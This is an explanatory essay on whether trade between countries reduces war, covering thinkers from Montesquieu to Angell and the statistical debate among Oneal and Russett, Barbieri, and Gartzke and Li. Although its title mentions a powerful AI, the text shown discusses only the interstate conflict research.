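# Does Trade Prevent War? The Evidence, and Whether Economic Ties Would Restrain a Powerful AI

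## What is the claim that trade prevents war, and how is it tested?

The commercial peace is the claim that trade between countries makes war between them less likely. It belongs to the liberal tradition in international relations, as does the better-known democratic peace, the claim that democracies rarely fight one another. Philosophers and economists have argued for the commercial peace since the eighteenth century, but Mansfield and Pollins wrote in *Economic Interdependence and International Conflict* (2003) that, despite centuries of heated debate, it had only recently been tested. Researchers now test it systematically by assembling records on pairs of states over many decades and checking whether the pairs that trade more have fewer military clashes. Their answers differ, in large part because they make different choices about which pairs to include, which conflicts to count, and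 what to compare.

### From Montesquieu to Angell

Montesquieu wrote in Book Twenty of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that commerce naturally inclines nations to peace. He reasoned that two nations that trade come to depend on each other, because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling, and all unions rest on mutual needs. He did not think commerce united individuals in the same way. He complained that in countries where people are moved only by the commercial spirit, they put a price on even the smallest acts of humanity.

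Kant extended the idea to all states in the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that the "spirit of commerce" is incompatible with war and sooner or later prevails in every state. Money, he argued, is perhaps the most dependable of a state's powers, so states promote peace out of self-interest and mediate wherever war threatens to break out. He did not expect this to make them more moral. He thought the mechanism reliable enough to make working for peace a duty, but not to predict the future. Montesquieu's argument is about two nations that trade with each other, so researchers can test it by comparing pairs of states. That method would miss part of Kant's argument, which covers all states together, because an outside power might stop a war between two others to protect its own trade.

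Norman Angell, an English journalist writing during the Anglo-German naval race, attacked the belief that a nation's prosperity depends on its military power. In *The Great Illusion*, Angell (1910) argued that conquest brings no profit because modern wealth consists largely of contracts and financial claims, which bind the economies of different countries together. A conqueror who confiscates property destroys the confidence on which those claims depend, and the collapse spreads to the conqueror's own economy. If the conqueror respects property instead, the wealth stays with the people who already own it. Angell pointed out that when Germany annexed Alsace, no individual German acquired any Alsatian property. He also noted that Belgian three percent bonds stood at 96 and German ones at 82, although Belgium had very little military power. But those prices reflected only what investors believed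 about safety, and German troops invaded Belgium in August 1914.

Angell argued that war brings no benefit, though readers have often taken him to say that it had become impossible. He rejected that reading before the First World War began. When critics said that the Balkan fighting of 1912 had disproved his theory, Angell (1912) replied in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* that "it is not the likelihood of war which is the illusion, but its benefits." The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* likewise says that Angell thought war irrational, the product of naive but common beliefs about power. On this reading, 1914 did not refute him, but his theory is harder to test. If rulers wrongly believe that conquest pays, economic ties may fail to restrain them, and a war between close trading partners is then evidence of the rulers' poor judgment rather than evidence against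 the theory. Angell also made an argument that is easier to test. He noted that the Balkans lay far from the main current of European economic development and had not formed the dense contacts that weakened old hatreds elsewhere. By that reasoning, war should be more common where economic ties are thin.

### Four rival expectations

The liberal view has competitors. Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, identified four propositions in the literature.

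Liberals hold that trade makes war less likely because a state that fights its trading partner loses goods, markets and revenue that it would have had in peace. This loss is part of the opportunity cost of war. According to *Globalization's Peace*, some liberals also argue that trading ties improve communication and reduce misunderstanding.

Realists assume that states must look after their own security because no higher authority will do it for them. They therefore see needing a partner's oil or grain as a weakness. The partner can threaten to cut off the supply, and the dependent state may use force to end its dependence. On this view, more trade would lead to more conflict.

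Barbieri associates neo-Marxist writers with the view that only balanced trade brings peace. She distinguishes interdependence, in which both countries need each other and are vulnerable, from dependence, in which mostly one country needs the other. Suppose that trade between two countries is worth 10 percent of the smaller one's GDP and 0.5 percent of the larger one's. Even if the volume of trade is large, only the smaller country has much to lose, and the larger can exploit this.

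The remaining possibility is that trade makes no difference. Governments may go to war for reasons of territory, security or survival that outweigh any plausible loss of trade.

In a regression of conflict on a single measure of trade, the liberal view predicts a negative coefficient, the realist view a positive one, and the skeptical view one near zero. Testing the balance view requires information on both partners. If trade reduces conflict in balanced pairs of countries and increases it in lopsided ones, the two effects can cancel, and a researcher who looks only at the average will conclude that trade does not matter. Theory and evidence also matched poorly at the end of the 1990s. Schneider and Barbieri (1999), in *Globalization and Peace*, found that the newest mathematical models predicted a negligible effect of trade, and in one important case an increase in conflict, while much of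 the statistical work supported a direct relationship that did not vary with context.

### How researchers build a test

The usual unit of analysis is the dyad-year, one pair of states observed in one year. France and Germany in 1908 are one row in the dataset, and the same pair in 1909 is another. Each row records whether the pair had a dispute that year, how much they traded, and other factors the researcher considers relevant. Researchers usually measure trade as trade dependence, the pair's trade divided by a state's GDP. With 190 states there are 17,955 pairs, so ten years of data contain almost 180,000 dyad-years.

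Most of the data on conflict come from the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which covers 1816 to 2014, and its earlier versions. A militarized interstate dispute, or MID, is an episode in which one state explicitly threatens, displays or uses military force against another state's government, officials, forces, property or territory. Coders rate the hostility of each dispute on a five-point scale.

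| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No militarized action | The target of a threat does not respond in kind |
| 2 | Threat to use force | A threat to attack or to impose a blockade |
| 3 | Display of force | Alert, mobilization, violation of a border |
| 4 | Use of force | Blockade, seizure, occupation of territory, clash |
| 5 | War | Sustained combat above a threshold of deaths |

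Many disputes involve more than two states, so researchers have to divide them into pairs. For 1993 to 2001, the Correlates of War Project counts about 300 disputes but more than 500 disputing pairs, leaving out pairs that were on opposite sides but never acted against each other. For years before 1993, the project had not systematically coded individual incidents, so a researcher must either assume that all opponents acted against each other or investigate case by case. Pairs from the same dispute are also not independent evidence. Germany's war with Poland in 1939 led directly to its war with Britain, and an analyst who treats the two as unrelated will be too confident in the result.

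Pairs of states that trade a lot also differ from other pairs in ways that affect conflict. Neighbors trade heavily, but they also have borders to fight over and armies within reach of each other. An analyst who ignores geography may find that trade is associated with conflict even if trade is harmless. Alliances can bias the result in the opposite direction, because allies may trade more and threaten each other less for reasons unrelated to commerce. Studies therefore usually compare pairs that are alike in distance, contiguity (a shared border or a narrow stretch of water between them), alliances, relative power and regime type. Controlling for these factors can also remove part of trade's effect from the estimate. If trade encourages states to form alliances and alliances keep the peace, for example, a study that holds alliances constant will miss that benefit.

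Researchers must also decide which pairs of states to include. Some pairs, such as Paraguay and Laos, have little opportunity to fight, so their peace says little about their foreign policies. Many researchers therefore keep only "politically relevant" pairs, which Lemke and Reed (2001), in *The Relevance of Politically Relevant Dyads*, describe as pairs of contiguous states and pairs that include at least one major power. Lemke and Reed caution that these pairs are not a random sample of all pairs, so selecting them may distort the inference. *Political Irrelevance, Democracy, and the Limits of Militarized Conflict* argues that distance does not suppress conflict enough to justify dropping remote pairs.

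The choice of which pairs of states to include matters especially when testing the effect of trade. Remote pairs of small states neither trade nor fight, so including thousands of them makes the absence of trade look peaceful. Removing them changes the group with which heavy traders are compared. Benson (2005) examined this issue in *The Relevance of Politically Relevant Dyads in the Study of Interdependence* because liberals had strong evidence that trade dependence lowers the probability of disputes, while an equally compelling body of work supported the opposite conclusion.

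### Odds, percentages and rare events

A dispute either occurs in a given dyad-year or does not. A straight-line model fits such an outcome badly, because it can predict probabilities below zero. Researchers instead use logistic regression, which works with odds: the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The model takes this form:

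ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × trade dependence + b₂ × distance + …

Here p is the probability of a dispute and ln is the natural logarithm. The analyst finds the values of a, b₁, b₂ and so on that make the observed disputes and quiet years most probable. A negative b₁ means that more trade goes with lower odds of a dispute when the other factors are held constant.

Suppose two countries that do not trade have a 2 percent chance of a dispute each year, so the odds are 2 to 98, or 0.0204. If b₁ is −0.35 for each percentage point of trade dependence and trade grows from nothing to 2 percent of GDP, the logarithm of the odds falls by 0.70, which multiplies the odds by about 0.50. The new odds are 0.0101, and the new probability is 1 percent. The change associated with trade can be correctly described either as a 50 percent fall in the risk of a dispute or as a rise from 98 to 99 percent in the chance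 of a year without one.

(Halving the odds roughly halves the probability only when the event is rare. If the chance of a dispute were 50 percent to begin with, halving the odds would reduce it to 33 percent.)

The absolute numbers are even smaller for war. If trade halved an annual risk of war of 0.1 percent, a pair of countries' chance of at least one war over fifty years would drop from about 4.9 percent to about 2.5 percent. Neither government might notice the change, but across 1,000 such pairs, the expected number of wars would drop from one a year to one every two years. Both calculations matter when interpreting estimates like those of John Oneal and Bruce Russett, the best-known defenders of the liberal view.

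These invented rates are close to real ones. The sample in Barbieri's 1996 study covers 1870 to 1938 and contains 14,341 dyad-years, 270 disputes and 14 wars. That is one dispute for every 53 dyad-years and one war for every 1,024.

The rarity of war also makes statistical estimates less reliable. When events are dozens to thousands of times less common than non-events, standard logistic regression can sharply underestimate their probability (King and Zeng 2001). Tomz, King and Zeng's *ReLogit* reports that correcting this problem changes estimated risks by as much as some published effects. Adding more peaceful pairs of countries does little to help. King and Zeng's *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* recommends keeping all the wars but only a tiny fraction of the peaceful cases, correcting for the sampling, and using the effort saved to measure the causes better.

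### Disputes and wars

In *The COW Typology of War*, Sarkees gives the Correlates of War Project's definition of war as sustained combat between organized armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. Only military deaths count, and massacres outside combat do not qualify.

Few events meet that threshold, which is the main reason most studies of trade count disputes instead. Suppose half the dyad-years in a sample the size of Barbieri's had high trade and half had low trade, and the 14 wars split 5 to 9 between them. Trade would appear to cut the risk of war by 44 percent, but a simple calculation of the uncertainty gives a 95 percent range from an 81 percent fall to a 66 percent rise. If the 270 disputes split in the same proportion, the range would be a fall of 29 to 57 percent, so there would be enough cases to detect an effect.

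However, disputes vary widely, and few come close to war. Gibler and Little, in *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2001*, show that coders applied two different rules. Some cases are military actions by one state against another. Others are included because a government protested after a foreign state targeted its private citizens, as when a patrol boat seizes a fishing vessel. Gibler and Little argue that these protest cases have different causes and that including them biases most analyses. The problem could be especially serious for research on trade, because more commerce puts more ships and traders within reach of foreign authorities. A rise in minor seizures would then look like evidence that trade provokes conflict. Some researchers count only disputes in which soldiers died, but Gibler and Little argue that this does not solve the problem.

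Even a reliable finding about disputes may not hold for wars. Suppose that 100 disputes arise among pairs of countries that trade little, and 5 percent of them become wars. Among an equal number of pairs that trade heavily, only 50 disputes arise, but 10 percent become wars, because partners with much to lose settle minor quarrels and fight only over serious ones. Trade has halved the number of disputes, but each group still has five wars. Conversely, trade could cause more small disputes while making governments stop well short of war.

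Researchers can address this by studying what starts a dispute separately from what makes it escalate. The political scientist Steve Miller describes these two approaches as the most common ways to study the causes of interstate conflict. He notes that selection models, which spread through the field in the late 1990s and early 2000s, let researchers estimate both stages together. The estimate for escalation to war still depends on the same small number of wars.

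## Do pairs of countries that trade more fight less?

The best-known evidence that trading partners fight less comes from the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett. In studies they published with several co-authors between 1996 and 2001, pairs of states had fewer militarized disputes when trade mattered more to their economies. The estimated reduction ranged from about 20 to 43 percent. Critics who reanalyzed the evidence with different statistical models found that the effect of trade disappeared.

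### How Oneal and Russett measured trade

The program grew out of research on democracy. In *The Liberal Peace*, Oneal, Oneal and colleagues (1996) took an earlier test of the democratic peace and added a measure of how much two states' trade mattered to their economies. For state i trading with state j, the measure in the later studies is:

dependence of i on j = (i's exports to j + i's imports from j) / GDP of i

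Each pair therefore has two values, and Oneal and Russett use the lower one as the pair's score. If trade is worth 10 percent of the smaller country's GDP and 0.5 percent of the larger one's, as in the earlier example, the pair's score is 0.5 percent.

This is a weak-link measure. One state can start a dispute on its own, so the danger should depend mainly on whichever state has less reason to hold back. The smaller country in the example may badly want to avoid a fight, but the larger one can still send its navy. Russett, Oneal and Davis (1998), in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, add that the less dependent state also gains less from any improvement in communication from trade. They also expect the less democratic government in a pair to determine most of the risk.

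The two calculations divide the same trade figure by each country's GDP, so the lower value belongs to the larger economy. A pair scores high only if its trade is large relative to that economy, which keeps the scores small. In the data that Oneal and Russett (2001) used for *Causes of Peace*, a value of 1.25 percent of GDP put a pair at the 90th percentile among contiguous states. The difference between heavy and light traders in these studies is often about one percentage point of the larger country's GDP.

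Russett and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ignores which goods cross the border, although some matter more than others, and investment, for which they could not find adequate country-to-country data. They use the previous year's trade figure so that a dispute cannot have reduced the trade that is supposed to explain it, but an older quarrel could still have reduced that trade.

### The Cold War studies

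Oneal and Russett (1997), in *The Classical Liberals Were Right*, tested whether countries that trade more fight less, using politically relevant pairs from 1950 to 1985. They concluded that scholars had underestimated the peaceful effects of both a state's trade with its partner and its total trade. Pairs whose trade was both high and rising had the fewest disputes.

A year later, Russett, Oneal and Davis reused the same data and equation but added a count of the intergovernmental organizations that both states belonged to. Their sample contains 19,752 dyad-years. They estimated the model with probit, a method similar to logistic regression, and then calculated the annual risk of a dispute for two bordering states with average values on the other measures.

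| Change from the baseline pair | Annual risk of a dispute | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | |
| Trade dependence one standard deviation higher | 6.5% | −30% |
| Trade dependence and its recent trend both one standard deviation higher | 5.8% | −38% |
| Both states fully democratic | 6.1% | −35% |
| Shared organizations one standard deviation higher | 7.2% | −23% |
| All of these together | 2.6% | −72% |
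| One state fully democratic, the other fully autocratic | 13.9% | +50% |

A standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the average. Here it is about 0.9 percent of GDP, inferred from the published coefficient and the two probabilities for trade. By this estimate, a fairly small increase in trade goes with almost as large a fall in risk as turning both governments into full democracies.

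The estimate for trade is imprecise, however. The coefficient is −21.1 with a standard error of 12.3, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −45 to +3. If the rest of the model is right, the 6.5 percent in the table could plausibly be anything from 4.2 to 9.8 percent, and the upper end is slightly above the baseline. If trade had no effect, chance would produce a coefficient at least this far from zero about 9 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The estimate for the recent trend in trade met that threshold.

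The imprecision probably has two causes. First, Russett and colleagues allowed for the similarity between different years of the same pair, which made their tests much more conservative than the ones they had published before. Second, trade tends to occur together with the other supposed causes of peace. Its correlation was 0.47 with shared organizations and 0.32 with democracy. When the same pairs have all three, as in Western Europe, their effects are hard to separate in a regression.

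### A century of data

A result based on data from 1950 to 1985 might reflect the Cold War more than trade. Western countries traded with one another, but they also faced a common enemy and relied on American protection. The 1998 study controlled for alliances, including indirect ones through the United States, but the result still needed to be tested in other periods.

In *The Kantian Peace* (1999), Oneal and Russett extended the analysis to almost 150,000 dyad-years from 1885 to 1992. They kept the trade-to-GDP ratio of the less dependent state as their measure. For the years before 1950, they assembled trade figures from League of Nations tables, *The Statesman's Yearbook* and national statistics. They used a partner's exports where a state reported no imports, interpolated between known years, and assumed no trade where neither state reported any. Even so, they had trade data for only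 61 percent of the pairs before the Second World War. The results changed little when they removed the zeros and then the interpolated values, and the pairs with missing data had disputes about as often as the rest.

Oneal and Russett's sample omits some important conflicts. It leaves out most of the pairs that fought in Korea and Vietnam and most Arab-Israeli pairs, because trade or GDP data were missing. They also dropped all but the first year of each world war. They argue that the missing data bias the test against their hypothesis, because most of the excluded pairs fought and did not trade. This is a reasonable argument about the correlation, but it does not show that trade could have stopped those wars, since hostility may have caused the absence of trade.

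Over the whole period, pairs of countries that depended more on trade with each other had fewer disputes, and this pattern held long before the Cold War. When Oneal and Russett allowed the effect to weaken as trade rose, they found that the benefit grew quickly at first and then leveled off. If that is right, going from no trade to some trade matters more than adding trade when there is already a lot.

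*The Kantian Peace* also tests for an effect of trade on the international system as a whole, which is closer to Kant's original argument than a comparison of pairs. It reports that disputes were less likely in years when average trade dependence was high, even between states that traded little with each other. But this result disappears in a separate analysis of 1885–1939, mainly because trade was higher on the eve of the First World War than in the 1920s and 1930s. A century provides many thousands of yearly observations of pairs of countries but only a few distinct eras of world trade, so the evidence about the system is much thinner than the evidence about pairs.

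Russett and Oneal's book *Triangulating Peace* (2001) combines their research, covering the same period and using the same measure of trade. It compares various pairs of states with a "typical" pair, holding constant alliances, relative power, distance, contiguity and whether the pair included a major power. In Oneal and Russett's summary of the results, disputes were 43 percent less likely when both states depended economically on their trade with each other. The risk was 33 percent lower when the less democratic state's democracy score was one standard deviation higher, and 24 percent lower when the two states belonged to many of the same international organizations. When all three conditions held, the risk was 71 percent lower.

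The last figure follows from the other three, so it adds no separate evidence. Reductions of 43, 33 and 24 percent leave 57, 67 and 76 percent of the risk, and 0.57 × 0.67 × 0.76 is 0.29, a reduction of 71 percent. This is what one would expect if each influence worked separately. Russett and Oneal believe that the three also strengthen each other, because democracies trade more and trade creates a need for common institutions, and that may be true. In the 1998 study, Russett and colleagues tested whether shared organizations made democracy or trade more effective and found no significant interaction, but they cautioned that the variables overlapped too much for a good test.

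### What a 43 percent reduction amounts to

Oneal and Russett give a baseline probability in the 1999 study of 3.1 percent a year among all pairs and 5.5 percent among politically relevant pairs. Applying the book's 43 percent to these figures gives:

- 0.031 × 0.57 = 0.018 for all pairs, a fall from 3.1 to 1.8 percent a year
- 0.055 × 0.57 = 0.031 for politically relevant pairs, a fall from 5.5 to 3.1 percent a year

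At the lower baseline, we would expect 18 disputes per thousand dyad-years instead of 31, so a single pair would go an average of 57 years between disputes instead of 32.

Most of these disputes involve no deaths, so in *Causes of Peace*, Oneal and Russett also analyzed fatal disputes, in which at least one member of the armed forces died. For two neighboring minor powers without an alliance, the estimated risk of a new fatal dispute fell from 0.86 to 0.58 percent a year when trade dependence rose from the 10th to the 90th percentile of neighboring pairs. That is a 32 percent reduction, compared with 20 percent for disputes of all kinds. Among a hundred such pairs, it would mean one fewer fatal dispute every three or four years. *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace*, a later study of fatal disputes between 1885 and 1992, also reports that trade reduces them independently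 of wealth. Democracy, by contrast, had no significant effect in pairs whose poorer member had a GDP per person below $1,400.

The effect of trade in these results is somewhat stronger for fatal disputes, which partly answers the objection that trade might reduce only trivial incidents, such as seizures of fishing boats. But a dispute can count as fatal with one death, which is still far from a war with a thousand.

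### Bennett and Stam's check

Researchers who build a dataset and choose a model may unintentionally settle on the version that gives the clearest result. In 2000, the political scientists Scott Bennett and Allan Stam tested many explanations of conflict together, using several estimators and sets of controls. They included a prediction of conflict from a game-theoretic model by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, which treats governments as strategic actors pursuing their own interests. They also used all pairs of states, including remote ones, which is a harder test of the liberal view.

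Oneal and Russett report that trade was significantly related to peace in nine of Bennett and Stam's twelve tests, which counted each pair of countries once, regardless of which state acted first. The results for democracy were stronger and in the expected direction in all twelve. Alliances significantly reduced conflict in only two tests, and shared membership in international organizations did so in none.

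Trade mattered in nine of the twelve tests, which is a good record, but the tests were not independent. They used largely the same history, so an error in the conflict data or an unmeasured cause of peace could affect all of them. They are useful for showing how much the result depends on the model.

### Does a history of peace explain the result?

Ordinary logistic regression treats France and Germany in 1908 and the same pair in 1909 as unrelated observations. But a pair that has just had a dispute is more likely to have another than a pair that has been at peace for forty years. Nathaniel Beck, Jonathan Katz and Richard Tucker proposed a simple remedy in *Taking Time Seriously* (1998). They pointed out that yearly records of disputes contain the same information as data on how long each spell of peace lasts. Analysts can therefore add the number of years since the pair's last dispute to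 the regression, either with a separate term for each number of years or with a smooth curve called a spline. According to *Back to the Future*, this became the standard method for such data.

An invented example shows why it matters to control for a pair's history of disputes. Suppose that pairs with a recent dispute have a 10 percent risk of another, and pairs long at peace have a 1 percent risk, however much they trade. If 80 percent of heavy traders and 50 percent of light traders have long been at peace, the average risk is 2.8 percent for heavy traders and 5.5 percent for light traders. An analyst who ignores the pairs' histories will conclude that trade cuts the risk by about half, even though trade has no effect in this example.

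In *Beyond ordinary logit*, Beck, Katz and Tucker (1998) applied their remedy to data that Oneal and Russett had given them. The effect of democracy remained significant, but the effect of trade did not. Beck, Katz and Tucker called the trade effect an artifact of the failure to account for time.

Oneal and Russett replied that the control can remove a real effect. Trade falls after a dispute and recovers slowly as merchants regain confidence, so trade and years of peace rise together. More importantly, past trade may be one reason a pair has been at peace for so long. In the example, suppose that 80 percent of heavy traders have enjoyed a long peace *because* they trade. Comparing only pairs with equally long records of peace would then show no difference in risk and miss the whole benefit of trade. Oneal and Russett therefore preferred generalized estimating equations, which allow for similarity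 between years but attribute disputes to trade and democracy first.

Without a control for past peace, the estimated effect of trade includes the effects of anything else that keeps a pair of countries peaceful for a long time, but adding the control excludes whatever trade itself contributed to that past peace. The true effect could well lie between the two estimates, and the choice of model cannot settle where.

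It helps to look at how trade performs when researchers apply the control to other samples. The results are mixed, though mostly favorable to Oneal and Russett:

- In the 1950–85 data, Russett and colleagues found that adding years of peace made the effect of trade *more* significant, at the 3 percent level instead of 9. The recent trend in trade stopped mattering.
- For 1950–92, Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, first repeated their critics' specifications. They found no relationship between trade and peace among all pairs, but they did find one among politically relevant pairs.
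- For 1885–1992, Oneal and Russett reported that trade reduced disputes whichever way they adjusted for time. Only the result for shared organizations depended on the method.

The contrast in the 1950–92 data may come from the remote pairs, which can hide a difference among states that have a real opportunity to fight. If so, the politically relevant sample gives the better test, but Oneal and Russett's finding for those years would then cover only neighbors and major powers, not every pair of countries.

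*Causes of Peace* addresses the same problem in more detail. Oneal and Russett's model includes the pair's record of fatal disputes in each of the previous seven years, along with seven years of trade, rather than a count of years since the last dispute. This distinguishes a pair that had one clash after decades of calm from a pair that clashed every year. It also allows a long history of trade to reduce the risk even after a recent dispute. The 32 percent reduction in fatal disputes comes from this model, and chance alone would produce a result that strong less than three times in a hundred.

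### Comparing each pair only with itself

Britain and New Zealand trade and do not threaten each other with force, but they also share a language, a monarch and legal traditions. Researchers who compare this pair with two countries that have none of these ties may attribute the peace to trade when it has other causes. Controlling for language would help, but pairs of countries may differ in many other ways that nobody has measured.

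In *Dirty Pool*, Green, Kim and Yoon (2001) argued that researchers who combine many pairs in one regression get biased results unless they deal with this problem, and that few in international relations had paid attention to it. Their solution was to give each pair its own starting level of risk, a technique known as fixed effects. In the usual notation, the equation becomes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = aᵢ + b × trade dependence + …

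Each pair i has its own term aᵢ, which absorbs everything about the pair that stays constant, whether or not anyone has measured it. The coefficient b then depends only on changes over time, such as whether Britain and New Zealand have fewer disputes in the years when they trade more. It no longer depends on whether they have fewer disputes than India and Pakistan. Using data for 1951–92, Green, Kim and Yoon found that neither trade nor joint democracy significantly reduced disputes.

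The method discards much of the data when the outcome is rare. If a pair never had a dispute, a very low aᵢ fits its record perfectly whatever the effect of trade, so the pair cannot help estimate b and drops out. When Oneal and Russett ran a fixed-effects model on their 1885–1992 data, it discarded 129,092 observations and kept 20,289, or about 14 percent. The discarded pairs include the partners that traded heavily and never fought, which liberals would regard as their best cases. Critics can fairly answer that such pairs are poor evidence anyway, because their history does not show how they would have behaved without trade.

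Oneal and Russett replied to Green, Kim and Yoon in the same issue of *International Organization*. In *Clear and Clean* (2001), they argued that 1951–92 is too short a period for fixed effects, because disputes, democracy and trade vary too little within most pairs over four decades. When they applied fixed effects to 1886–1992, the results again supported the liberal view. This agreed with their 1999 fixed-effects run, in which trade reduced disputes at the 5 percent significance level. They offered the result as additional support, because they did not recommend fixed effects for these data and doubted that the method was useful in general.

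Their reply weakens the claim that fixed effects eliminate the trade finding, because failing to detect an effect in a short period with little variation is not good evidence that the effect is absent. But the longer period creates another problem, because fixed effects remove only the differences between pairs that stay constant, and fewer things stay constant over a century than over forty years. In 1990, unlike in 1890, France and Germany were both democracies and were allies. The equation accounts for those changes, but not for France's nuclear weapons or the American troops stationed in Germany. If such omitted changes made war less likely while trade was growing, the model would attribute part of their effect to trade.

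## Why did Barbieri find that trade raises the risk of disputes?

Katherine Barbieri's 1996 study is the best-known evidence against the commercial peace. In her data, pairs of countries with extensive trade ties had more militarized disputes than other pairs. Her disagreement with Oneal and Russett is probably due in part to their different measures of trade ties. Oneal and Russett divide the trade between two countries by GDP, while Barbieri divides it by each country's total trade, so a country that trades little with anyone can score high on her measure and low on theirs. The result also depends on the control variables and on how researchers treat missing trade figures.

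### What the 1996 study found

Barbieri's sample for 1870–1938 included 270 disputes but only 14 wars. She controlled for contiguity, joint democracy, relative capabilities and alliances, and found that extensive interdependence made disputes more likely. She called the influence of economic ties on disputes dramatic, but found no influence on wars.

Barbieri found a roughly U-shaped relationship between interdependence and the risk of disputes. Low to moderate interdependence went with fewer disputes, and extensive interdependence went with more. Trade was most likely to promote peace when both partners depended on each other, which partly supports the view that balance matters. But when dependence was extreme, disputes became more likely whether it was mutual or one-sided.

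Her 14,341 dyad-years average about 208 pairs of countries a year, roughly the number that 21 countries can form. The League of Nations had 42 founding members in 1920, which could form 861 pairs, so the study covers only part of the world in that period.

Barbieri's data included only 14 wars, so the result for wars is much weaker evidence than the result for disputes. If the dyad-years are divided equally between heavy and light trade, as in the earlier calculation, a simple test at the 5 percent level would detect a difference only if the wars split at least 12 to 2. Such a test would detect a doubling of the risk under heavy trade only about one time in ten, but it would detect a fall to a tenth of the risk almost nine times in ten. Barbieri's result therefore counts against the idea that trade makes war nearly impossible, but trade could have halved or doubled the risk without her being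 able to tell.

### Salience, symmetry and interdependence

Barbieri started with how much of a country's total trade went to one partner. For country i trading with country j:

trade share of i = trade between i and j / total trade of i

Goenner notes in *Uncertainty of the Liberal Peace* that the data available for 1870–1938 influenced this choice. Total trade comes from customs records, while GDP has to be estimated for the whole economy.

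Each pair has two trade shares, and Barbieri combined them in three ways:

- salience = √(share of i × share of j)
- symmetry = 1 − |share of i − share of j|
- interdependence = salience × symmetry

Salience is high when the relationship matters to both countries' trade. Symmetry is 1 when the two shares are equal and falls as they move apart. Two countries that barely trade with each other also have high symmetry, because both shares are close to zero, so high symmetry alone doesn't mean the relationship is strong. Interdependence is high only when the shares are both large and similar.

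Her full model includes all three measures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × salience + b₂ × symmetry + b₃ × interdependence + …

The effect of salience at a given level of symmetry is b₁ + b₃ × symmetry, so no single coefficient in this equation gives the effect of trade. If b₁ were 10 and b₃ were −12, for example, more salience would raise the risk of a dispute when symmetry was 0.5 and lower it when symmetry was 1.

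The coefficients are also hard to estimate separately. If two countries have trade shares of 1 and 2 percent, salience is 0.0141 and interdependence is 0.0140. The two measures are almost identical for any pair with small shares, so estimates of their separate effects depend on a few pairs with large shares. Goenner points out that the signs of the trade coefficients differed across the four models in the 1996 study, and this may be one reason why. Barbieri based her conclusions on the full model.

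### The same pair on both measures

In the earlier example, trade between two countries was worth 10 percent of the smaller one's GDP and 0.5 percent of the larger one's. Suppose this trade is $10 billion, so the GDPs are $100 billion and $2 trillion. Suppose also that the smaller country's total trade is $40 billion and the larger one's is $400 billion.

The trade shares are 10/40, or 25 percent, for the smaller country and 10/400, or 2.5 percent, for the larger one. This gives:

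- salience = √(0.25 × 0.025) = 0.079
- symmetry = 1 − (0.25 − 0.025) = 0.775
- interdependence = 0.079 × 0.775 = 0.061

The pair's score on Oneal and Russett's weak-link measure is still 0.5 percent.

Now suppose the larger country loses most of its other partners and its total trade falls to $100 billion. It still trades $10 billion with the smaller country, and for simplicity its GDP stays the same.

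| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trade between the two countries | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Larger country's total trade | $400 billion | $100 billion |
| Larger country's trade share | 2.5% | 10% |
| Smaller country's trade share | 25% | 25% |
| Salience | 0.079 | 0.158 |
| Symmetry | 0.775 | 0.850 |
| Interdependence | 0.061 | 0.134 |
| Oneal and Russett's score | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Barbieri's interdependence score more than doubles, although the two countries trade exactly as much as before. Oneal and Russett's score does not change.

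There is a case for each measure. Oneal and Russett argue that a country that does most of its trade with one partner may still have little reason for restraint if trade is a small part of its economy. Goenner finds this reasonable but replies that a country with many important partners may not worry about losing a minor one. In the example, the $10 billion may matter more to the larger country after its other trade has collapsed, because it has fewer alternatives, and only Barbieri's measure reflects that change.

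### Gartzke and Li's algebra

The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Quan Li offered an explanation for the opposite results in *Measure for Measure* (2003). They showed that a simple identity connects the two measures through openness, a country's total trade divided by its GDP:

trade between i and j / GDP of i = (trade between i and j / total trade of i) × (total trade of i / GDP of i)

Trade dependence equals trade share times openness. Before its trade collapsed, the larger country in the example had a trade share of 2.5 percent and an openness of 20 percent, so its dependence was 0.5 percent. Afterwards its dependence was still 0.5 percent, because its trade share had risen to 10 percent while its openness had fallen to 5 percent.

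So trade share equals dependence divided by openness. A high share can mean that a country trades a lot with one partner or that it trades little with everyone else. For example, one country might trade 2 percent of its GDP, all with a single neighbor, while another trades 60 percent of its GDP equally with 30 partners. Both have a dependence of 2 percent on each partner, but the first country's trade share with its neighbor is 100 percent and the second country's share with each partner is 3.3 percent. If open countries are more peaceful for any reason, a researcher using trade share could find that "interdependence" goes with conflict, even though trade with a particular partner reduces it.

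Oneal (2003), in *Measuring Interdependence and Its Pacific Benefits*, agreed with Gartzke and Li on all the major points. He added estimates for all pairs of countries, with a control for time since the last dispute. An increase of one standard deviation in trade dependence lowered the risk of a fatal dispute by 62 percent, and the same increase in openness lowered it by 25 percent. He considered trade share a poor measure of interdependence because it does not reflect how important the trade is to a country's economy, and therefore to its politics.

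However, the identity does not guarantee that the two measures will have opposite signs. Suppose dependence and openness both reduce conflict, and doubling either has the same effect. A regression on trade share alone would then give a positive coefficient only if openness varied more, in proportional terms, than dependence. That seems unlikely, because a country's openness might range from 5 to 100 percent, a factor of 20, while its trade with particular partners can range from almost nothing to several percent of GDP, a much larger factor.

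Hegre (2005), in *Identifying How Trade Matters in Empirical Studies of Interstate Conflict*, raised a similar objection. He found Gartzke and Li's formula very useful but argued that some of their conclusions hold only under very restrictive assumptions. He wrote that trade share does not generally measure how cut off a country is from world trade, and that it will not be associated with a high risk of disputes if dependence is associated with a low risk. He attributed the apparent effect of trade share to substitution between partners, because a country whose total trade is fixed can trade more with one partner only by trading less with others. Hegre also suggested that openness may be a proxy for country size. Small countries tend to trade a larger part of their GDP, and they may have fewer disputes because their armies cannot reach as far.

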